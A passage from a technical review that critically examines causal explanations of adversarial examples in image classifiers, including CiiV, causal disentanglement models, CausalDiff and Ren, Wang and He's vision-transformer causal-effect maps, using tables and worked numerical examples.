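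They support the assumption about coverage with an intuition about human vision rather than measurements, and the assumption can fail in both directions. In Fawzi and colleagues' line images, a faint difference in brightness covers every pixel. A score that adds up this difference over the visible pixels grows in proportion to coverage, so the loss would not penalise it, even though a tiny change to the image can reverse it. In other images, masks centred on a dog and on the opposite corner can show equal areas but very different amounts of the dog. The loss would then penalise the network for responding to the dog.

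The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' description of confounders. The formula uses the same k for every mask, but elsewhere they describe confounders as local patterns that a mask either includes or misses, which would make k vary. If two masks show equal areas, k disappears from the loss, which then only encourages similar features under both masks.

Tang and colleagues limit their claim to fragile patterns. They exclude ordinary confounders, such as keyboards, which often appear beside monitors, because a small perturbation can't add or remove a keyboard.

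### Coloured blocks and CIFAR-10

To demonstrate the mechanism, Tang and colleagues built a dataset with a known confounder, using 10,000 training images of triangles, squares and circles, each scattered with small coloured blocks. Each block has an 80% chance of being the colour assigned to the image's shape (blue for triangles, green for squares and red for circles) and a 10% chance of being each of the other two colours. They attacked an ordinary network and a CiiV network with PGD. The attack on the ordinary network mainly recoloured the blocks and barely changed the shapes, while the attack on the CiiV network altered the shapes.

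So a network can learn a planted confounder, and an attack on that network will exploit it. But Tang and colleagues set the perturbation budget at 128/255, half the full brightness range, so that the attack would always succeed. The usual 8/255 is far too small to turn a blue block green. Block colour is therefore a confounder in this dataset but a robust feature at the usual budget, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the faint patterns in natural photographs are confounders.

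Tang and colleagues compared CiiV with several other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the image and combines the network's predictions for them. RandAugment alters images at random and isn't a defence by itself.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10, max norm 8/255 | AutoAttack, max norm 8/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
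| Ordinary training | 94.42% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44% | 47.06% | 40.10% | 75.02% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 50.75% | 43.23% | 82.48% |
| CiiV with RandAugment | 89.12% | 55.01% | 47.14% | 83.77% |
| Adversarial training with PGD-10 | 83.94% | 47.19% | 43.18% | 55.46% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35% | 59.72% | 54.21% | 78.97% |

CiiV matched adversarial training under the max-norm AutoAttack without using any adversarial examples, and combining the two did better than either alone. But several of Tang and colleagues' results suggest that most of these large gains don't come from the causal reasoning. Plain noise, which involves no instrument and no assumption about coverage, came within about three points of CiiV under the same attack.

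Removing the causal loss is a more direct check. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network had 0.0% accuracy under the max-norm AutoAttack. Masking alone raised this to 18.32%, and adding the causal loss raised it to 23.05%. Tang and colleagues argue that training on masked images approximates CiiV with every α set to 1, and also discourages reliance on unstable patterns. That may be so, but most of the gain still doesn't depend on the assumption that separates causal effects from confounding ones.

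In the third result, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the max-norm AutoAttack rose from 43.23% to 57.25% with one random version of each masked image instead of three, and fell to 37.87% with five. Tang and colleagues think less averaging suppresses more confounding patterns. But the noisier outputs may simply make the attack less effective. Buntender, in *AutoAttackFix*, points out that AutoAttack underperforms on models with random outputs because it uses a single run to decide whether an image has fooled the model.

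Tang and colleagues did test for misleading robustness in other ways. Unlimited perturbations reduced accuracy to zero or chance, adding PGD steps beyond about 100 didn't strengthen the attack, and gradient-free attacks were weaker than gradient-based ones. None of these tests averages the gradient over many random draws, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence. According to a copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench doesn't accept randomised defences because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. No other group seems to have published a re-test of CiiV.

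### Does separating the causal signal help?

If reliance on non-causal patterns makes networks fragile, networks that separate causal from non-causal information more cleanly should be more robust. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, tested this prediction on four causal models: CAMA, CausalAdv, CaaM and DICE. CaaM uses an attention mechanism to divide the image's features, and DICE collects samples of confounders by masking out the pixels that matter most to a reference classifier. They trained each model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked it with seven versions of PGD, FGSM and a third gradient-based method.

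They measured separation as one minus the distance correlation between a model's causal and confounder signals. Distance correlation is zero only if two quantities are independent, so a separation of 1 means the signals are independent. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack averaged over the seven attacks.

| Model | Adversarial training | Separation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
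|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | No | 0.930 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 |
| CausalAdv | Yes | 0.845 | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.332 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 |
| CaaM | No | 0.064 | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 |

Across all 12 trained models, greater separation of the causal signal correlated with a smaller drop in accuracy under attack (r = −0.820, p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that such separation improves robustness, but caution that four designs and three simple datasets can't settle the question.

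But the size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness. A model that gave every image the same label would have no drop, and CAMA's drop is small partly because it was rarely right even before the attack. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was only 0.429 and not statistically significant. Adversarial training also complicates the comparison, because CausalAdv and DICE used it and CaaM, by far the most fragile model, didn't.

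CausalAdv's high separation can also be explained by its "style" signal containing almost no information about the image. A network's reconstruction of the pixels from that signal scored 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An empty signal is independent of everything, so the high separation doesn't show that CausalAdv found the image's style and separated it out.

CausalAdv's accuracy in this comparison is roughly in line with the original results. In a later re-test, however, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *CausalDiff* that CausalAdv's two versions kept only 8.76% and 24.36% accuracy under the max-norm AutoAttack, against the original 54.09% and 51.56%. They don't explain the gap. One of the two re-tested models also had only 70.22% clean accuracy, well below the original figures, so the re-tested models may have been worse copies.

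### CausalDiff and the limits of separation

CausalDiff, the defence that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed, uses a graph much like the one behind CausalAdv. A variable S holds what determines the label, such as a horse's eyes and ears, and a variable Z holds everything else, such as its colour and the background. Together they generate the image X, while S alone generates the label Y. Training aims to maximise

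I(X; S,Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ · I(X; S,Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first two terms make S and Z describe the image and S predict the label. The third keeps S and Z from duplicating each other, and the last limits unnecessary detail.

To classify an image, CausalDiff first adjusts its pixels to make it more probable under a diffusion model. It then searches for the values of S and Z that best explain the adjusted image, and predicts the label from S. On CIFAR-10, CausalDiff reached 90.23% accuracy on clean images and 83.01% under the max-norm AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested reached 70.90% under the same attack.

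They also took the system apart. The table gives accuracy under the same attack.

| Version of CausalDiff | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 83.01% |
| Pixel adjustment and an ordinary classifier, without S and Z | 74.61% |
| Search for S and Z, without pixel adjustment | 69.14% |
| Same, trained without the term that separates S from Z | 65.04% |
| S straight from the trained encoder, without search or adjustment | 0.00% |

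Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the encoder in the last row to separate S from Z. It reached 91.99% on clean images, but the attack defeated it completely. Evidently, an attacker can still change the part of an image that the network treats as causal, even when the network has learned to separate causal from non-causal parts. Most of the robustness came from the search and the pixel adjustment, while the explicit separation term added about four points.

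Both steps involve randomness and an optimisation loop at test time, which RobustBench also excludes, so 83.01% may be too high. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did let the attacker compute gradients through the whole procedure. They also ran an attack that averages over 20 random draws, but it reduced accuracy less than AutoAttack did, leaving it at 88.48%.

Their experiment on artificial data fits poorly with the confounding explanation. They drew s and z independently, computed the label from s alone, and mixed both into the input. No confounder connected z to the label, yet PGD with a budget of 1.2 reduced an ordinary two-layer network's accuracy to zero. The causal model kept 71.8% accuracy at a budget of 6.4, so the collapse was avoidable. Modelling how the data arose may therefore improve robustness even where there is no spurious correlation.

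### Faint patterns and spurious ones

The causal accounts tend to treat patterns that people ignore as non-causal. Zhang, Gong and colleagues, for instance, reason that if a perturbation leaves human decisions unchanged, it must act on nuisance factors. But an object's class can cause a pattern that is too faint for people to see. Cat fur might have a fine, regular texture that dog fur lacks. A network that used this texture would be relying on a real effect of the animal being a cat, and a small perturbation could still reverse the texture.

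A better test would break the correlation between faint patterns and labels in the training data, without changing the rest of each image, and see whether ordinary training then produced a robust network. In the dataset of shapes and blocks, this would only require colouring the blocks at random. For natural photographs, the closest experiment is Ilyas and colleagues' filtering of CIFAR-10, which made an ordinarily trained network partly robust. Their result supports the idea that networks are fragile because they rely on faint predictive patterns, but it would be the same whether those patterns came from a confounder or from the objects themselves.

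## The 2022 argument from spatially discontinuous causal effects

The causal accounts described so far concern what a network learned from its training data. In *Towards Interpretable Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Causal Inference*, Ren, Wang and He (2022) kept the network fixed and intervened on the image, removing one region at a time to see which regions supported the network's answer. Their argument therefore addresses why a given perturbation succeeds on a given image, not why training made the network vulnerable. Two groups had tried related measurements in 2019.

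### Causal effects of units inside a network

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, measured the causal effects of internal units. They inserted an autoencoder into a trained network and trained it to gather scattered features into a few "concepts" while barely changing the network's output. They then intervened on one unit at a time, usually by setting it to zero, and computed

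effect = P(outcome | do(unit = value)) − P(outcome)

averaged over the unit's values. They repeated this on images with a random 10% of their area masked and on images attacked with FGSM at a max-norm budget of 0.3, which is a conspicuous change if pixels run from 0 to 1. The table gives the effects in hundred-thousandths. CheXNet is a network that looks for 14 diseases in chest X-rays.

| Network and unit | Unaltered images | Random masking | FGSM |
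|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet, level 10, unit 7 | 1,377.5 | −1.15 | −0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST, level 2, unit 3 | 49.5 | −1.89 | −0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, level 2, unit 7 | 24.6 | −4.11 | −2.57 |
| ImageNet, level 3, unit 2 | 42.0 | 6.10 | −5.18 |
| ImageNet, level 9, unit 10 | 893.2 | 7.24 | −28.9 |
| ImageNet, level 13, unit 6 | 67.6 | 0.24 | −6.87 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that causal effects are very sensitive to adversarial perturbations and could be used to detect them. At the CheXNet unit, the effect shrank by a factor of more than 2,000 under FGSM, but it also shrank by a factor of more than 1,000 when they masked random pixels. Random masking is not an attack, so such a large drop doesn't show that someone has attacked the image.

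The sign of the effect looks more promising on ImageNet, where all three values were positive under masking and negative under FGSM, but this pattern doesn't hold on the other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, masking and FGSM both gave negative values. At the CheXNet unit, masking gave a negative value, while two of the four attacks tested gave positive ones. Yang and colleagues studied only a few units, reported no measure of spread, and didn't test how many adversarial examples the method would catch.

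They also plotted causal effects pixel by pixel over chest X-rays to reveal attacks that are hard to spot on class activation maps, a common way of highlighting the parts of an image behind a decision. They therefore published the idea of mapping causal effects across an adversarial image three years before Ren and colleagues used it.

### Decisions that depend on a few pixels

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that an adversarial example fools a network through a relatively small number of pixels with a large influence on the answer. They measured this influence with integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. It compares the image x with a baseline b, such as an all-black image:

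attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of the score in pixel i, along the straight line from b to x

Suppose the score is 2p + q², with inputs p = 1 and q = 3 and a baseline of zero. The slope in p is always 2, so p receives 1 × 2 = 2. The slope in q rises steadily from 0 to 6, with an average of 3, so q receives 3 × 3 = 9. These add up to the full score of 11.

Jha and colleagues ranked the pixels by attribution, blacked out the highest-ranked ones, and checked whether the label changed. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) both search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

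| Images | MNIST, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% to 76%, depending on the budget |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| CW | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |

This kind of masking changes the labels of adversarial examples more often than those of clean images, but a detector based on it would raise many false alarms. On ImageNet, a system that rejected every image whose label changed would reject 71% of PGD examples and 33% of clean photographs. If one image in 100 were a PGD example, only about 2% of the rejected images would be adversarial.

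The results also don't show that the wrong answer depends on only a few pixels. An attack that minimizes the perturbation tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance could change the label back. This would explain why labels changed most often for CW and DeepFool on ImageNet, although those attacks didn't stand out on MNIST. Masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help separate the two explanations. If the adversarial labels changed almost as often, closeness to the boundary would be the better explanation.

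The evidence for concentration is stronger for visible patches. Jha and colleagues added a banana patch, a toaster patch or a small baseball patch to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The banana succeeded on 347 photographs, the toaster on 376 and the baseball on 747. Masking the top 0.4% of pixels then changed the label of 98.14% to 99.71% of the successful examples, and most of the masked pixels lay inside the patch. But an attacker who can change only one part of a picture has to concentrate the influence there, so we can infer little from this about faint perturbations spread over the whole image.

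Jha and colleagues also tested only the largest mask at each level, because they assumed that removing pixels with positive attributions can only weaken the answer. That is true of a linear score, but in a deep network the effect of one pixel can depend on the others, so a small mask might change the label and a larger one change it back. They cite Chalasani and others' finding that adversarial training concentrates attributions on fewer features. They regard this as complementary to their own result, but it means that concentration alone isn't a sign of fragility.

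### The causal model

Ren, Wang and He divided the image into regions and tried to identify which ones caused the wrong answer. MindSpore's *论文精讲* (2022), a Chinese-language article in the researchers' own voice on the website of Huawei's deep-learning framework, describes adversarial training as brute force because it makes a network memorise its errors without anyone understanding them. It also says that adversarial training hardly generalises from one type of adversarial example to another. The claim about generalisation is too strong for attacks within the same budget, since the leading RobustBench entry builds on adversarial training and still classifies most images correctly under AutoAttack.

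Their causal graph contains these variables:

- Z, the causes of the image that determine its label, such as the object's true class;
- R, all the other causes, such as background and noise;
- x₁ … xₙ, the regions of the original image;
- A, the method of attack;
- x′₁ … x′ₙ, the regions of the adversarial example;
- y, the network's output.

Ren and colleagues treat everything except the adversarial regions and the output as a hidden confounder. This confounder could distort an estimate of one region's effect, just as the setting of a dog photograph can distort an estimate of the effect of grass.

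They avoid the problem by intervening on the adversarial example. They remove one region, run the network again, and subtract the new output from the original to get that region's effect. A successful adversarial example makes the network output the wrong label, so regions with positive effects support the mistake.

*Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes causal discovery, which looks for the causal structure in data, from causal inference, which takes a structure as known and measures the strength of its effects. Ren and colleagues do causal inference. They acknowledge that the direction of causation is their largest prior assumption, because observation alone can show that two variables are linked but not which causes the other.

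In practice the graph adds little, because the subtraction would be just as valid without it. Hidden causes are a problem when a researcher compares different photographs, but here the same network processes the same photograph twice, with and without one region. There is also nothing to average over, because the method uses a single image and a deterministic network, though Ren and colleagues call the result an average causal effect. The graph does help explain why researchers should remove regions instead of correlating them with the output.

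### Removing a region with self-attention

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so an experimenter who removes a region has to fill the gap, and the filling can affect the output.

Ren and colleagues therefore used a vision transformer (ViT). Transformers were developed for language processing, where sentences vary in length, so they can accept any number of input pieces, called tokens. A ViT turns each square patch of an image into a token. A common version cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. To remove one patch, the experimenter leaves out its token and gives the network the other 195.

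This works because of self-attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. Each token receives a weighted average of values from all the tokens present, with weights that add up to one. Suppose there are three tokens, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 4, −2 and 1. The average is

0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6

Without the first token, the remaining weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4 and the average becomes −0.8, so the token's effect is 2.4. If the experimenter had instead replaced the patch with a black square of value 0, the square would have kept the patch's attention weight of 0.5, making the average −0.4 and the effect 2.0.

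Leaving out a token is a cleaner intervention than painting over a patch, but a ViT trained only on complete images may still react to an incomplete set of tokens in ways unrelated to the missing region's content. Removing patches one at a time can also miss combined effects. If either of two patches is enough to produce the wrong label, removing just one will change little, so both will seem unimportant.

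The effect maps are also limited to a ViT. Adversarial perturbations fool convolutional networks and even logistic regression, which have no self-attention, so extending the explanation to other classifiers requires separate evidence.

### What the effect maps showed

Ren and colleagues mapped the effects for clean and adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MindSpore lists three differences or regularities that they found:

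- Regions with a positive effect are sparser in adversarial examples than in clean images.
- The effects are less continuous in adversarial examples. Neighbouring regions are likely to have completely opposite effects, with one strengthening the current answer and the other weakening it.
- In adversarial examples, the regions with a positive effect usually lie where the picture already had a lot of texture, and seldom in plain background.

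They interpret the concentration in textured areas as a sign that attacks tend to modify an image's content rather than create something from nothing. This fits Menn and colleagues' finding that perturbations do more damage on the object than on the background, and Tang and colleagues' suggestion that attacks exploit local textures.

Ren and colleagues also measured sparsity and continuity, using averages called mS and mTV. "TV" usually stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. For example, if a row of four patches in a clean image has effects of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, so the total variation is 0.02. If the effects in an adversarial example are 0.06, −0.03, 0.05 and 0, the differences are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05, so the total variation is 0.22.

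Both rows add up to 0.08, so they would contribute equally to the answer in a model that just added the effects of its patches, even though one row is eleven times as discontinuous as the other. Doubling every number in a map doubles its total variation without changing the pattern, so comparisons between clean and adversarial images have to account for differences in scale.

Sparsity and discontinuity are separate properties. Three neighbouring patches that support the wrong label form a sparse pattern with few jumps, all at the edge of the cluster. A chessboard of supporting and opposing patches has a jump at every border, but half of its patches support the label, so it isn't sparse.

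### The argument in steps

One can set out the argument as follows:

1. The true class, the background and the attack can affect the network's output only through the regions of the image it receives. (Assumed)
2. Leaving out a token removes one region and disturbs nothing else, so the change in the output is that region's causal effect. (Assumed)
3. Fewer regions support the network's answer on adversarial examples than on clean images. (Measured)
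4. Neighbouring regions have opposite effects more often on adversarial examples than on clean images. (Measured)
5. The regions that support the answer on adversarial examples lie mostly in textured parts of the picture. (Observed on the maps)
6. These patterns are the means by which the perturbation changes the answer, and not side effects of the change. (Assumed)

The argument's conclusion is that an adversarial perturbation causes misclassification by altering existing texture so that a few regions support the wrong label, often next to regions that oppose it.

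The assumption about the causal graph is safe, because a classifier receives information about the world only through its input. The assumption about leaving out tokens is a reasonable approximation. The argument is weak where it infers the cause of the error from a pattern in the effects. The measured maps of clean and adversarial images differ, but they would also differ if the network first moved toward the wrong label for some other reason and the maps changed as a result.

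Ren and colleagues claim in their abstract that their model reveals the "working mechanism" of adversarial examples. In the MindSpore article, however, they present discontinuity as one of several observations and do not derive the wrong answer from it. The thesis that spatial discontinuity causes misclassification is therefore stronger than the one they explain there. *Causal effects of adversarial attacks on AI models in 6G consumer electronics* (2024), which also proposes to compare the causal effects in original and adversarial images, starts from the premise that nobody yet understands how adversarial examples deceive models.

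### Detecting and correcting adversarial examples

Ren and colleagues used their observations to design two defences. According to their abstract, neither needs an extra model or extra training. Both divide the regions of an image into several groups and give each group to the unchanged classifier separately.

The detection method compares the answers for the groups with the answer for the whole image, and leaves the image unclassified if they differ clearly. It relies on sparsity, because when only a few regions support the answer, some groups may contain none of them.

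Suppose an image has 196 patches in four groups of 49, and the network adds up their contributions. On the clean image, every patch adds 0.02 to the score in favour of the correct label, so each group supports that label by 0.98. An attack then makes three patches support the wrong label by 2 each. The whole image now favours the wrong label by 6 − 193 × 0.02 = 2.14. But at least one of the four groups contains none of the three attacked patches and still supports the correct label by 0.98, so the system detects the disagreement.

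The same method can fail when effects are discontinuous but not sparse. Suppose the patches form a chessboard in which half support the wrong label by 0.05 and half oppose it by 0.03, so that the whole image favours the wrong label by 1.96. If each group contains a nearly equal mix of the two kinds of patch, every group favours the wrong label by about 0.5. All the answers then agree, and the system accepts the image. Good detection results would therefore support the observation about sparsity, but would be little evidence about whether discontinuity matters.

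The other defence tries to recover the correct label by having the groups vote. Ren and colleagues propose it for physical attacks, in which someone makes large, visible changes to part of a scene, for example with a printed patch. In the example with three altered patches, voting works if all three are in the same group, because the other three groups outvote it. If they are in three different groups, the wrong label wins by three votes to one. Voting therefore suits attacks confined to one part of the image, provided that the patches from that part are grouped together. Its success against printed patches would not explain why faint perturbations work, because an ordinary attacker doesn't have to confine the changes to one part of the image.

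Ren and colleagues report that their methods outperform state-of-the-art defences under various attacks, and they describe the detector as a simple strategy that beats many existing methods. Both methods require modest extra work, because the classifier must run once more for each group and the detector needs a threshold for disagreement.

A detector of this kind also needs testing against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to avoid it. Ren and colleagues included such experiments. The obvious strategy would be to look for a perturbation that fools the network on the whole image and on every group at once, which would tend to spread support for the wrong label across the picture. If such a perturbation can be as faint as an ordinary one, sparse support isn't necessary for misclassification. To test discontinuity the same way, the attacker would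 look for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the effects of neighbouring regions similar.

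## Whether spatial discontinuity causes the error or accompanies it

If jumps between neighbouring regions cause the wrong answer, they should behave like a cause when someone manipulates them. The spatial account then makes these predictions:

- Successful attacks should make the effects more uneven across the image.
- Smoothing the effects should restore the correct answer.
- Attacks that leave the effects smooth should fail.

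Ren, Wang and He compared maps of clean and adversarial images. A better test of whether discontinuity causes the error would be to smooth the effects, or to attack the model without disturbing them. If the discontinuity is only a symptom, removing it could leave the model's answer unchanged.

### Four regions and a linear score

An invented example shows how easily the cause and the symptom can occur separately. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the effects of four regions in a row and chooses the correct class when the total is at least 5. On the clean image, the effects are 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1, which total 8.2, and the jumps between neighbours total only 0.7.

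If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the most they can lower a region's contribution to the score is 0.01 times the sum of the region's absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear calculation. Regions with sums of 10, 400, 20 and 300 lose up to 0.1, 4.0, 0.2 and 3.0. If each sum is 182.5 instead, every region loses up to 1.825. The last row of the table shows a different kind of change, which raises two regions by 3.0 and lowers the other two by 3.0.

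| Change to the image | Effects of the regions | Total | Summed jumps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 8.2 | 0.7 | Correct |
| Attack, weights 10, 400, 20, 300 | 1.9, −1.8, 1.7, −0.9 | 0.9 | 9.8 | Wrong |
| Attack, weights 182.5 each | 0.175, 0.375, 0.075, 0.275 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Wrong |
| Cancelling changes, weights 300 each | 5.0, −0.8, 4.9, −0.9 | 8.2 | 17.3 | Correct |

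With uneven weights, the attack produces the pattern Ren and colleagues describe, in which neighbours have opposite effects. The attack does the same damage with even weights, but leaves the jumps unchanged. The cancelling changes produce the largest jumps and cause no error. In this classifier, discontinuity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the error. The two appear together in the uneven case because the large weights in two regions both lower the total and create the jumps.

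Smoothing the effects by replacing 1.9, −1.8, 1.7 and −0.9 with their average, 0.225, removes every jump but leaves the total at 0.9, so the answer is still wrong. Smoothing could restore the correct answer only if the network responded to the arrangement of the effects as well as their sum. A deep network might, since it doesn't simply add up the effects of different regions, but that claim needs its own evidence.

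The example also shows why it is difficult to correct a measure of discontinuity for the scale of the effects. The obvious correction is to divide the summed jumps by the summed sizes of the effects. That ratio is 0.09 for the clean image and 1.56 after the uneven attack. But it also rises about ninefold, to 0.78, after the even attack, which shrinks the effects and leaves every jump unchanged. A study that reported only the ratio would mistake this for a rise in discontinuity.

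### Smooth perturbations

Several attacks succeed with smooth perturbations, which is not necessarily evidence against the spatial account, because a smooth perturbation can have uneven effects. If all the weights in the four regions have the same sign, the attacker lowers every pixel by 0.01. This perturbation is uniform, yet with weights totalling 10, 400, 20 and 300 in the regions, the jumps still rise to 9.8. Conversely, if the weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel and their absolute values add up to 182.5 in each region, the perturbation also alternates from pixel to pixel, but its effects stay smooth.

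In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) tried to make perturbations that stay invisible even when magnified. They linked each pixel to its neighbours, more strongly where the colours were similar, and smoothed the perturbation along these links. The resulting perturbation is smooth wherever the picture is smooth, but can be noisy in textured areas and change sharply at the edges of objects. They added this smoothing to every step of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack's search, and more crudely to a Euclidean version of PGD. The table gives the success rate and the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 photographs.

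| Attack | MNIST network | ImageNet, InceptionV3 | ImageNet, ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| CW, smoothed | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |
| PGD | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| PGD, smoothed | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |

Smoothing made CW's perturbations shorter, which surprised Zhang and colleagues because an added constraint should make an attack's task harder. But ordinary PGD found even shorter perturbations on all three networks, so unsmoothed CW was evidently far from the best solution. Its improvement may reflect a weakness in its search more than an effect of smoothness. Smoothing did make PGD's task harder, as expected.

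Smoothing reduced attack success more against an adversarially trained InceptionV3, from 95% to 75% for CW and from 100% to 69% for PGD. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, however, it raised CW's success from 93% to 99%.

An attack on an ordinary network therefore doesn't need fine noise in the flat parts of a picture. This is only weak evidence against the spatial account, because the perturbations may still be rough in textured areas, where Ren and colleagues found most of the regions that support the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier attacks that used low-frequency perturbations whatever the picture contained, either by filtering out fine detail or by building the perturbation from smooth waves. Those perturbations are smooth even in textured areas, but to learn whether their effects are smooth too, someone would have to remove regions from the attacked images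 and measure the changes.

### Smoothed gradients and concentrated budgets

*A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sign function in FGSM with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For gradients of −0.2, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.2, FGSM uses −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. With a steepness of 5, the new rule uses about −0.76, −0.24, 0, 0.24 and 0.76, so pixels with small gradients change less. Each pixel's change still depends only on its own gradient, so the method does not smooth the perturbation across the image, and neighbouring pixels can change in opposite directions.

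The other half of the method concerns space. Xu and colleagues zeroed one square patch of the image at a time, much as one would to map causal effects, and looked for the patch whose removal most reduced the network's confidence in the correct label. They then gave the attack a larger perturbation budget in that patch and its most sensitive neighbours than in the background.

Xu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together in a single-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with no pixel moving by more than 8/255. FGSM alone succeeded on 82.6% of images. Concentrating the budget on the sensitive region raised this to 83.6%. Smoothing the gradient lowered it to 82.1% but shortened the average perturbation from 1.72 to 1.43. The combination succeeded on 83.2%, so concentrating the budget gained about one percentage point with or without smoothing. If attacks worked because their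 effects were uneven, one might expect a larger gain from targeting the region with the largest effect, though the study didn't measure how uneven the effects became.

In a ten-step comparison, their attack succeeded on 99.4% of images with an average perturbation length of 0.73, while PGD succeeded on 100% with an average length of 1.28. The shorter length may not come from concentrating the budget, because the listed settings limit their attack to 4/255 both inside and outside the sensitive region, and PGD to 8/255. If the two 4/255 limits aren't added together, their attack did not concentrate its budget spatially in this test. Halving PGD's limit would also have roughly halved the length of its perturbations.

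Xu and colleagues also note that the strongest perturbations overlap with the regions whose removal most reduces confidence. They take this as a sign that the attack learns to target the network's weak points. But an attack that gives those regions a larger perturbation budget will tend to produce that overlap regardless of what the network has learned.

### Attacks on a single patch

A perturbation confined to a small square is at the opposite extreme from a smooth one. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks on vision transformers, including Patch-Fool, which they set to alter only one of the network's input patches. On 384-by-384-pixel ImageNet photographs, it succeeded 75.7% of the time against a transformer with 16-pixel patches (576 per image) and 63.1% of the time against one with 32-pixel patches (144 per image). It fooled a smaller transformer, DeiT-Tiny, 94.9%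 of the time.

Changing a single patch is thus often enough to cause misclassification. The altered patch would probably have a very different effect from its neighbours, which fits the spatial account. But this difference would follow from the rules of the attack, as with the visible patches that Jha and colleagues tested. Self-attention may also spread the patch's influence, since every other patch can draw information from it. The effect map might then be smoother than the perturbation.

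### Where the attack changes pixels and where the changes matter

The best evidence that perturbations and their effects have different spatial patterns comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues, in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*. To measure how much each region helps the attacker, they divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, let an attack change only some of the regions, and recorded the size of the perturbation it needed. They then let the attack change one more region and recorded how much smaller the perturbation could be.

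A region's contribution depends on which other regions the attack can already use, so Wang and colleagues measured it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. The rule averages a player's contribution over the possible groups of other players, giving each group size equal weight. Suppose an attack needs a perturbation of length 10 when it can use neither region A nor region B, 6 with only A, 8 with only B, and 5 with both. Adding A shortens the perturbation by 4 if A comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so A's share is 3.5. Adding B shortens it by 2 or 1, so B's share is 1.5, and the two shares add up to the full reduction of 5. An attack that can't change anything can't succeed, so they added a border around the picture that the attack could always use.

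They did this for a Euclidean and a max-norm attack on three networks and four datasets. The max-norm attack often spread its changes almost evenly over the image, yet the important regions were concentrated, for example on a face. To compare two maps, they rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, took the smaller and larger value at each point, and divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, so that identical maps score 1. The two attacks' maps of important regions scored between 0.68 and 0.76, and their maps of perturbation size scored between 0.47 and 0.67. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5. Each figure is an average over only ten images, but the maps of important regions were more alike than the maps of perturbation size in all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

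An even perturbation can therefore affect the network's output much more in some regions of the image than in others, and which regions matter most depends more on the image and the network than on the type of attack. We would expect this if the network's sensitivity varied across the image, as the weights do in the four-region example. It is not evidence that the unevenness itself causes the misclassification.

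The difference between changing a region and affecting the answer also matters in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses class activation maps to find the region of importance, which the classifier relies on, and defines the region of attack as the pixels that the attack changed by more than a threshold. But FGSM changes almost every pixel by the same amount, so any threshold would mark nearly the whole image or none of it.

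The proposed defence is more informative in principle. It blocks out the pixels inside the region of attack but outside the region of importance. If this restored the correct answer and blocking an equal area elsewhere didn't, the changes in those pixels would have contributed to the error. That would show that the location of the changes matters, but it wouldn't show that jumps between neighbouring pixels matter.

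### Interactions among perturbed pixels

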